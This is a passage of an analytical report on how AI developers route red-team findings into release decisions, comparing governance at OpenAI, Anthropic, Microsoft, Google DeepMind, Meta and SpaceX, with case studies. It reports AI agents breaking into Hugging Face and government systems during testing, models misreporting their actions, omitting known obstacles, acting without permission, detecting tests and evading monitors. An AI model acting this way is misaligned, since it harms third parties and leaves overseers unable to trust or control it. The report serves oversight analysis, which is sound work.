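OpenAI could have withdrawn this power as easily as it had granted it. Withdrawing it became harder in October 2025, when the company restructured its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation, which has a public purpose as well as shareholders. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and obtained commitments from OpenAI in return for not objecting.

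Under Delaware's conditions for OpenAI's recapitalization, the company's safety committee must remain part of the nonprofit and can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. On safety and security, the corporation's directors may not consider shareholders' gains, only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the same rule for directors. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

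The committee can therefore act on a danger that nobody anticipated when OpenAI set its thresholds. For example, if Heron scored just below High but gave one expert tester alarmingly good advice about a nerve agent, the committee could hold the model back even if the advisory group concluded that it had not crossed the threshold.

The committee's main weakness is that it depends on others for information. Under the 2024 arrangement, the company leaders who brief it on safety tests for major releases also decide whether to launch. The committee has regular contact with the safety teams, which should help. But its part-time directors could easily hear a summary of Heron's tests as thin as the three-minute briefing that Columbia's mission managers received.

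Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It also reported that every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter sat on the corporation's board too. Delaware had given OpenAI a year from the restructuring to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. By early September 2026, OpenAI had not named the second of these directors or published the document that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell exactly which decisions count as "safety and security". The campaign is a critic working from public information, and the committee may have help that OpenAI hasn't mentioned.

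Opinions on the committee differed from the start. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for it. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since testified that the committee formally asked for delays twice, so it has made some use of its power.

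### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The policy sets a lower threshold for serious harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. It prohibits deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

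The new policy did not change who decides on releases, since it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the new policy, and the board committee sees the important changes.

The older framework has needed revision too. In it, OpenAI promised that if a model reached the Critical threshold, the company would halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards, which it left for a later version. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the threshold for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber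 Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, the first model to do so. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had still not updated the framework.

A company's promise to stop until it writes a standard depends heavily on who writes the standard. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and Leadership then decides, as usual. The chief executive can therefore decide both what the standard should be and whether a model meets it, although the board can reverse his decisions.

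OpenAI went further with training than with releases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving scores. The company would prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before starting or continuing a reinforcement learning run.

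*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. A colleague who did not write the safety case for a training run looks for holes in it and writes a "dissent report", and the training team has to reply. The reviewers include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority safety alert, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these practices into effect when it published the guidelines.

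The run therefore needs every reviewer's agreement, which is a much stronger check than a recommendation. Including the research head and chief scientist doesn't weaken this check, even if both are eager to proceed, because neither can overrule the head of safety. But the guidelines apply to training, so if the head of safety approved Heron's training in January and became worried about nerve agents in April, she would have no equivalent veto over the launch.

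### Anthropic

Anthropic relies more on a single official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for much of the work of applying the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. Under version 2.2 of the policy, which applied until February 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model was safe enough to deploy. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of the decision.

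Kaplan is well qualified to understand a red team's findings, and his seniority should make him hard to ignore. But he is also a co-founder who helps lead the company's science, so he has a large stake in its models and is not independent of its success. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, is somewhat further from the product. In 2025 it belonged to the policy department rather than to research or product.

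In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). Under the old version, if a model reached a fixed level of ability, Anthropic would stop training it unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reported that the new version replaced this with more flexible responses. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but that discretion gives a red team no rule to enforce.

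Version 3 relies more on published Risk Reports, which estimate both the overall risk from Anthropic's models and the marginal risk, meaning how much the models add to the danger that already exists. Suppose rivals' models already give useful help to 100 would-be poisoners a year, and Heron would raise the total to 103. Heron's marginal contribution is three, so a company might reasonably decide that withholding it would achieve little. If ten companies each released a similar model for the same reason, they would together help 30 more poisoners.

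According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's board and the Trust must both approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk. This is the closest the policy comes to giving people outside management a veto. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The framework does not require the board's approval.

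The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its main power is to choose and remove some of the company's directors, and that share is designed to grow to a majority. It could replace directors who kept approving reckless launches, but that would take much longer than the seven weeks between Heron's training and its release. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

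In April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the Trust more immediate powers. The trustees can request an outside review of a Risk Report and have a say over who conducts it, and the company must brief them regularly (Anthropic, 2026). The say over reviewers looks valuable given the results in Gujarat, because the trustees could reject a reviewer known for being lenient.

For the nerve agent finding, Anthropic's experts would document what Heron could do, and the Responsible Scaling Officer would determine how the finding changed the company's risk assessment. If Anthropic justified the launch by arguing that rivals' models were just as dangerous, the board and the Trust would have to agree. Otherwise, the trustees could ask for an outside review. Employees who thought the company was breaking its policy could also report it, under rules against retaliation that Anthropic expanded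 in early 2026.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's central AI Red Team is separate from its product teams. The company's Office of Responsible AI sets company-wide rules and oversees reviews before release, so a product team has to satisfy people outside its own department. According to Microsoft's 2025 transparency report, these reviews covered the leading models added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release in its own Phi family of models.

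Under a separate Microsoft policy from February 2025, the final decision on deploying models with the most dangerous capabilities goes higher, to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates. Staff first assess the model before and after adding safeguards and recommend whether to deploy it. They must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers or their delegates must also check that staff made a good-faith attempt to discover what the model could do. This check is useful because a weak test might otherwise be mistaken for evidence that the model is safe.

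From 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI also ran a joint Deployment Safety Board. The two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, and the board examined several of OpenAI's models before release, including GPT-4. Staff documented the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them.

A joint board has an advantage over an internal one because neither company's chief executive can dismiss the other's representatives. Microsoft also had its own customers and reputation to protect. But it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and planned to build the same models into its products, so it too stood to gain from a launch. Such a partner can catch a careless mistake but is less likely to object when a delay would cost both companies money.

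### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind's reports on its Gemini models describe "assurance evaluations" run by people outside the team that builds the model. These evaluators give the developers only general findings and keep the test questions secret, so that the developers can't train the model to pass. The results go to the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal review body that senior executives have chaired.

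Under the September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, if a model has reached one of the critical capability levels, Google should not make it generally available until the "appropriate governance function" has judged the safety case adequate. As written, this approval is required, which makes it stronger than the advice OpenAI's group gives. But the approval comes from within Google's management, and the framework's wording lets Google choose which body gives it.

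Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, the research or product teams review the remaining risk, with help from reviewers in other fields as needed. A leadership team can then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. The framework rules out releasing a model in the "high" risk category and calls for a halt to development in the "critical" one. Because the product teams help review the product they build, they have a chance to argue for a lower rating before the leaders see it.

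In August 2025 xAI, which became SpaceX's AI unit when the two companies merged in February 2026, published a framework under which it planned to make a named owner responsible for each major risk. The framework also set numerical pass marks, such as that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests it ought to refuse.

A fixed number is harder to dispute than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize", but this one is not very strict. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who asked Heron about nerve agents in 20 different ways would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The framework also relied mostly on fixed tests, and a skilled red teamer usually finds attacks that such tests miss.

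### The arrangements side by side

The years show the date of the main documents behind each row.

| | Where the testers sit | Who receives their findings | Who decides on release | Who else can stop or reverse it | What the documents leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025–26) | Safety teams, plus outside red teamers | Safety Advisory Group, then Leadership | The chief executive or his designee | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | The full terms of the committee's authority |
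| Anthropic (2025–26) | Several teams, including a Frontier Red Team in the policy department in 2025 | Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer and the chief executive, under the 2025 version | The board and the Trust, when the case rests partly on marginal risk | What happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree |
| Microsoft (2025) | A central red team outside the product teams, plus product teams' own testers | Central reviewers, then executive officers | Executive officers or their delegates | Nobody specified below the board | Which executives decide |
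| Google DeepMind (2025) | Partly outside the model's development team | Responsibility and Safety Council | The "appropriate governance function" | Nobody specified | Which body has the last word |
| Meta (2025) | Not specified | Research and product teams, then a leadership team | The leadership team | Nobody specified | Who belongs to the leadership team |
| SpaceX, formerly xAI (2025) | Not specified | Owners of each major risk | Not specified | Nobody specified | Who applies the pass marks |

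### Who holds the blocking power

None of these arrangements lets red teamers veto a model's release. They produce evidence, other staff turn it into a recommendation, and executives decide. OpenAI's board committee has the strongest formal power to stop a release, but its members don't test models and rely on management for much of what they know.

Heron's red team would therefore depend on a series of people to pass on its warning. Suppose the testers are sure about the nerve agent finding, and each of three groups (the staff who write the report, the advisers and the executives who brief the board) has a 90% chance of passing it on without softening it. The directors would then have about a 73% chance of hearing the original warning. If the testers could also brief the directors themselves, a softened report would matter much less, even though the formal power to stop the launch would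 be the same.

The arrangements are also weak on the terms of the testers' jobs. The policies cover which capabilities to measure at length, but give much less detail on who sets the testers' pay, who can dismiss their leader, or how long they get to test. OpenAI's training guidelines do hold senior leaders accountable for safety in their performance reviews. That gives leaders a reason to listen to the red team, but it does not protect a red teamer they would rather not hear from.

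### The companies' case for executive control

The best argument for leaving the decision with executives is that someone has to weigh a release's dangers against its benefits, and a red team sees mostly the dangers. Like the tester in the earlier cost example, it may hold back launches that should go ahead. A chief executive can consider what customers would gain from Heron, whether a filter would be enough, and what would happen if a less careful rival launched first.

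Executives are also easier to hold responsible than a committee of testers. If Heron helps somebody make a nerve agent, a court or regulator will want to know who approved its release. A red team with a final veto could badly damage the company without answering to shareholders or the public. OpenAI's rule against filibusters has a similar justification, since an advisory group that could block a decision by failing to reach one would have an unintended veto.

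Anthropic defends its new policy mostly by pointing to competition. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member objected to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". If a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the public may be less safe. A fixed trigger can also be wrong, because the people who wrote it knew less than the people applying it two years later.

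This is a reasonable objection to a rigid rule, but it also shows why outsiders might not want to rely on executives' judgement. The pressure from rivals that makes a binding promise hard to keep will also be there when the executives decide about Heron. In the Greek story the board member alluded to, Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he expected to judge badly once he heard the Sirens.

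The argument from accountability also has a gap. A chief executive answers mainly to directors and investors, who also lose money if a launch is late, while most of the people a nerve agent could harm have no say in the company. The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring partly address this by requiring its directors to ignore shareholders' interests on safety matters. But outsiders can't easily check whether a director has done so, especially one who also sits on the board of the corporation that sells the model.

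The companies' arguments mostly count against a final veto and are much weaker against one that the chief executive can override. If the head of Heron's red team could refuse the launch, and the chief executive had to give the board written reasons for overriding the refusal, the chief executive would still make the decision and answer for it. He could still take account of rivals, and no committee could stall him. OpenAI would need to change little to adopt this rule, because it already documents its advisory group's reasoning and gives its board the power to reverse a launch decision.

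## What has happened when safety testing met a launch date at AI companies?

Outsiders learn about AI companies' internal arguments over launches through leaks, former employees and the companies' own announcements. Most of the known cases concern OpenAI. In some, executives kept to a launch date despite staff's worries, and in one, the company cancelled a launch after its own researchers objected.

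### Bing, GPT-4o and shorter tests

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 without approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4, then confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of the model. It also confirmed that the board had reviewed the tests only afterwards, so the board could not have blocked them beforehand. The evidence is firm because a named witness described the episode and Microsoft admitted it against its own interest.

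OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had fixed the date in advance and that the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing was over. The newspaper also reported that the Preparedness team had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. A member of the team told the Post that a week had been enough to finish the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

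EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* summarises a 2025 Financial Times article about OpenAI's testing in general. The article reported that OpenAI gave testers "just a few days" for work that had once taken weeks or months. According to the summary, testing took more than six months for GPT-4 and less than a week for o3, a 2025 model. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

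This comparison exaggerates the change if the six months covers all of OpenAI's work on GPT-4 before release, while the week covers only the time some testers had. Automation can also save a lot of time on fixed tests, but it helps less when people need time to think of a new attack. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

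### Two employees write to the executives

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) revealed the exchange in September. According to Business Standard's republished copy of the article, the employees said the company added no security measures afterwards.

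The newspaper's reporters saw the emails, which the employees wrote before anyone knew what would happen in July. That makes them better evidence than the earlier accounts of rushed testing, which relied on memory. But the employees are anonymous, and readers can't tell how specific their warnings were, whether testing was their job, or how long the extra monitoring would have taken to set up. OpenAI responded to the story by saying it was committed to safety and to dealing promptly with reported problems.

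The executives gave the release date as a reason to carry on, but nobody asked these employees to change a finding or keep quiet. Employees can still report honestly under this kind of pressure. These employees had also already reached top leadership, so they didn't need a better reporting line.

### The missed signals before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran code on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and also reached systems belonging to others, including OpenAI. In its running account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls this the most severe activity of its kind it has identified from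 its models.

The dates below come from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, as described in Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet when they are not allowed to |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
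| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another internal alert goes off |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits this publicly |

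The main attack therefore came about six weeks after the first sign of trouble and 11 days after OpenAI's staff looked into the June alert. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's shorter summary has "should" instead of "could". Only the summary's wording admits a mistake, because "could" means just that an earlier response was possible.

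We can't tell whether the on-call staff's decision on 27 June was careless or just unlucky, because security tools raise many false alarms and we don't know how many similar alerts had proved harmless. The response to what was observed in May is harder to excuse, because agents that go online against the rules have already broken out of the test, whatever they do next. If the people on call in June had never heard about the May observation, each signal would have seemed less serious than the two together.

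In their emails, the employees had asked for better monitoring. In May and June, people and tools did detect that something was wrong, but the test went on. More monitoring would have produced more warnings, but OpenAI also needed somebody who would act on them. A wish to keep release dates, which had shaped the executives' answer to the emails, may also have made staff reluctant to stop the test. This is a guess, because the published accounts of the June decision don't give the staff's reasons.

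A red team with a veto over launches could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI wasn't launching anything. Two models took part, and most of the intrusion came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European reporting rules may not cover that model either. For Heron, this would mean that the head of the red team needs the power to stop a test as well as a release. OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have had that power, but the test kept running by default, like a product that ships unless someone blocks it.

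According to Sabin, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. A reporting line unique to OpenAI is therefore unlikely to fully explain these incidents.

### A delay, then a release

After the incident, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. On 1 September it confirmed that it had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and said it now considered them good enough. It released Astra two days later, at first giving only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking skills.

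OpenAI had evidence for this decision. It built a test modelled on the incident, with tasks so hard that a model might try to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's behaviour was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading the company's monitors when researchers told it to.

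OpenAI ran these tests, set the standard and judged that Astra had met it. It disclosed the monitoring problem, which counts in its favour, since a company that only wanted to justify a launch could have left that out. Outsiders knew about the delay by late August, when Sabin reported it. But OpenAI announced just two days before the release that the protections were good enough, so outsiders had little time to question that judgement.

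### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled its next launch, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Gangwar (2026) suggested in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the company might have announced the model at its developer conference on 29 September. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), OpenAI researchers raised the concerns behind the cancelled release during internal testing. The article calls the cancellation a rare case. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might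 be unsafe.

The evidence that safety concerns led to the cancellation is fairly strong, because a named official gave specific, unflattering reasons on the record. The evidence about who made the decision is much weaker. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes it to the company without naming a decision-maker or mentioning the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or someone he designates would normally decide, and the committee could also have stopped the launch. Kolter's testimony shows that the committee has asked for delays before, but nothing in the accounts of this case suggests that it did so. Jain may have made the decision, recommended it or only explained it.

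Beaumont says the launch was delayed, while Zeff says it was scrapped. OpenAI's next Astra model was GPT-6.2, so Zeff's account turned out to be more accurate.

This is the best public example of testers' findings stopping a launch at an AI company, but the circumstances were unusual. The Hugging Face incident had prompted Alabama's attorney general to investigate. OpenAI had just disclosed more cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by getting into government websites without authorisation, and had paused its most advanced training again the week before. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Releasing a model that ignored limits and misled users that week would have seriously embarrassed even an executive who did not care about safety.

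OpenAI also gave up less by cancelling than it might seem, because customers already had a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. Two smaller launches, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, had followed the previous week. The choice would be harder for a company whose only new product had failed its tests while a rival's was selling well, and the cancellation is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do in that position.

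### How its successor passed

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the cancellation had delayed the company by about two to seven weeks compared with an October launch. In the meantime, it released GPT-6.1 Terra, another model from the cancelled generation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether Terra deceives users, one of the problems Jain had described in GPT-6.1 Astra.

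OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which includes a section on "blocker deception", alongside the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes the card at length, reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. OpenAI also found that the new model was easier to jailbreak, and adjusted which risky requests it refused. The company concluded that the model met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks and its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

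OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was not always honest about its actions, and seven weeks later released another model that was somewhat worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting known obstacles. The two decisions could still be consistent, since leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action, and GPT-6.1 Astra had a second problem. But outsiders can't see how far the first model fell below OpenAI's standard for release or how far the second exceeded it, so they have to trust the company's judgement about where that standard was.

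Jain had compared the failed model with its predecessor, and OpenAI made the same comparison when it explained its decision about GPT-6.2. This is a practical way to catch a sudden decline, but it works less well against a slow one, as NASA found with the foam. Mowshowitz goes further. He thought GPT-6 Astra was already badly aligned, and argues that similar scores on later models mean the company is falling behind, because the models get better at detecting tests while the dangers grow. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting tests. That makes the scores less reliable, though it does not prove that the model was less safe than its predecessor.

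*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of testing by SecureBio, an outside organisation that assesses how much AI models could help someone misuse biology. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model went on sale four days after that.

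SecureBio found a gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model will help someone evade that screening. With the filters around the model switched off, the first version of Astra refused only 2.1% of such requests, while earlier test versions of OpenAI's models had refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards always refused, so ordinary customers would not have got this help directly. But an attacker might get past the filters, and OpenAI can turn them off for customers it trusts. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI sent it a version that refused every time, even without the filters.

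That exchange looks like red teaming working as it should. The tester had versions of the model without some or all of its safeguards, which Heron's testers asked for and never got. It chose its own methods, had 18 days, and found a problem that OpenAI fixed before the launch. There is no sign that anyone had to threaten to block the launch. It is unclear from this case whether OpenAI would have postponed it if the fix had taken another month.

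### Restricted releases at Anthropic and Google

Other companies have withheld models too, usually by limiting who can use them. In an early example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. On 1 September it launched Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and reserved Mythos 5.1 for chosen organisations, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

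*OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the industry analyst firm Futurum Group, finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each keep their models' strongest hacking abilities out of general release and offer them through programmes for vetted customers. OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak, Anthropic's is called Glasswing, and Google's restricted product is called Flash Cyber.

These are real limits on what the companies could sell, and customers can easily verify them. But we can't learn much from them about testers, because a restricted launch can result from a red team's objection, a lawyer's advice or an executive's own caution, and outsiders can't tell which from the announcement. A restricted launch is also a commercial compromise, because the company still has paying customers and can advertise its model as too powerful for general release.

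### The launches nobody hears about

Suppose Heron's red team finds a serious flaw, the launch executive agrees to wait ten days, and the engineers fix it. Nobody has a reason to call a journalist. The company never announced the original date, so customers don't know the launch was late. If the executive overrules the testers instead, one of them may resign, talk to a reporter or save the emails.

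This can badly distort the public record. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, 80 end with a delay or a repair and 20 end with the company overruling its testers. If outsiders hear about 5% of the first kind and half of the second, they know of four cases in which the testers prevailed and ten in which they lost. Testers would seem to lose 71% of the time, when they actually lose 20% of the time. The true figures might be better or worse.

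Some biases favour the companies. Firms like to publicise their restraint, and all the examples of restricted releases above come from announcements that also promoted a product. Some disputes never begin, because a tester given three weeks instead of six finds nothing to object to, or finds a problem and decides that raising it isn't worth the trouble. These cases produce no leak or delay that would reveal them, and they are where a reporting line might matter most.

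The record also contains far more about OpenAI than about its rivals, and a company that disclosed nothing would look safer than OpenAI. OpenAI may be more careless, but the difference could also come from the many reporters who cover it, the unusual number of former employees who speak publicly, and the long technical report about its worst incident.

Companies could reduce this problem without revealing secrets by publishing, for each major model, the launch date planned when testing began, the actual launch date, how long the testers had, what they recommended, and who made the decision. SecureBio has already published part of this for GPT-6.2 Astra. With 20 of these records from several companies, anyone could check how often a serious finding changed a launch date.

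### Did the reporting lines make the difference?

OpenAI's executives answered the two employees' worries with a release date, but the company later cancelled a launch because its researchers were worried. The little public evidence suggests that the testers had not gained a more independent reporting line in between. Reports in July said the head of safety's role was passing to an executive who also ran research. If that arrangement was in place by September, the team that got the launch cancelled had no separate reporting line.

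The consequences of ignoring a warning had clearly changed. Before July, the company had a deadline to meet and the danger was still hypothetical. By September, it had publicly admitted to an attack on another firm, faced a subpoena, and had the White House's attention. The most polluting plants in Gujarat cut their pollution for a similar reason.

The warnings also differed in that the employees were worried about something that might go wrong during testing, while the researchers had results showing that a model did worse than its predecessor. A measured decline is easier to act on than a worry, just as a threshold set in advance is easier to defend than a tester's judgement. With two events and at least three differences between them, nobody can tell how much each difference affected the outcomes.

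Independence did not guarantee that OpenAI would listen, either. The New York Times also reported that outside security researchers had found bugs that exposed OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company at first disregarded their reports. The researchers were free to be blunt because OpenAI did not control their pay or promotion, but they could not make anyone inside the company act and had no say over releases.

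The cases show that a warning can reach the top of an AI company and still be overridden to meet a deadline, and that internal testers sometimes win. This is a narrower claim than the one about testers escaping political pressure. The cases can't show how the same warning would have fared under a different reporting line, because no company is known to have changed only its testers' reporting line. The employees' emails come closest to suggesting what a different line could have done. They went to executives who had promised the dates. If they had also gone to the board committee, its directors would at least have known in the spring that the company was giving up monitoring to move faster, and could have asked what had happened when agents turned up on the internet in May.

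## Can a team inside the company be independent enough?

Even if a company takes its red team out of the product reporting line, protects its budget and sends its findings straight to the board, the testers still work for the company, and the directors who read their findings still want the model to sell. Some critics conclude that no internal arrangement is good enough and that someone outside the company should decide which models go on sale.

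### The argument that it cannot

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra over its own researchers' concerns, but found it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one making it. Some of Jackson's reasons are specific to OpenAI, which had repeatedly failed to contain its models and apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had got into government medical data. But the main argument applies to any developer. A company profits from having the best model on the market, and companies that are behind have even more reason to take risks. Users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson wants governments to assess new models and decide whether they are safe to release.

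A reporting line can shield testers from pressure from everyone except the people at the top of it, who can have enormous sums at stake. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock market listing set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. At a valuation of $2 trillion, a release delay that cut the company's value by 1% would cost its shareholders $20 billion.

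Much of the harm from a bad release falls on people outside the company. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who blames competition for unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people".

The argument is stronger for dangers that also threaten the company's own interests, because a better reporting line can settle a conflict between the product manager and the company but not one between the company and everybody else. If Heron leaks customers' files, customers will leave, so the company as a whole wants to know about the flaw even if the product manager would rather not. Moving the testers out of his control solves most of that problem. If Heron helps a stranger make a nerve agent, the victims probably won't be customers, and nobody may ever trace the help back to the model.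 A chief executive who cared only about profit could read an honest report and launch anyway.

Giving the decision to a government wouldn't remove every conflict of interest either. Basu writes that President Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and an official who works for him might be reluctant to block an American model. The official would also need somebody to find the flaws. OpenAI's own researchers found the ones in GPT-6.1 Astra, so Jackson's argument counts against letting a company make the final decision but doesn't count against it employing testers.

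### What insiders can do better

Outsiders often see much less than a company's own testers do. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of the nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might misbehave when the stakes are high. They worked only from the company's internal report, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* describes their review as "relatively lightweight".

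An outside evaluator who depends on what the company supplies may be too harsh. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the case rested on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too crude to show much. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed with it because other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it. Someone who had worked with the model every day might have needed less persuading. But METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", a mistake the company's own staff had not caught.

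According to Duball, Trump told reporters that AI models are so complex that outsiders find it very hard to examine them. Part of that difficulty comes from how much access companies choose to give. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 Anthropic had brought six METR employees into its offices and given them company equipment and internal tools. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests. Outsiders who work in a company's offices can learn much of what insiders know, but probably not in the three weeks that Heron's testers got.

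Outsiders can also be less independent than insiders. Gujarat's pollution auditors worked for firms separate from the plants they audited, but the plants chose and paid them, and the auditors' reports were badly wrong until someone else did so.

### The White House accord

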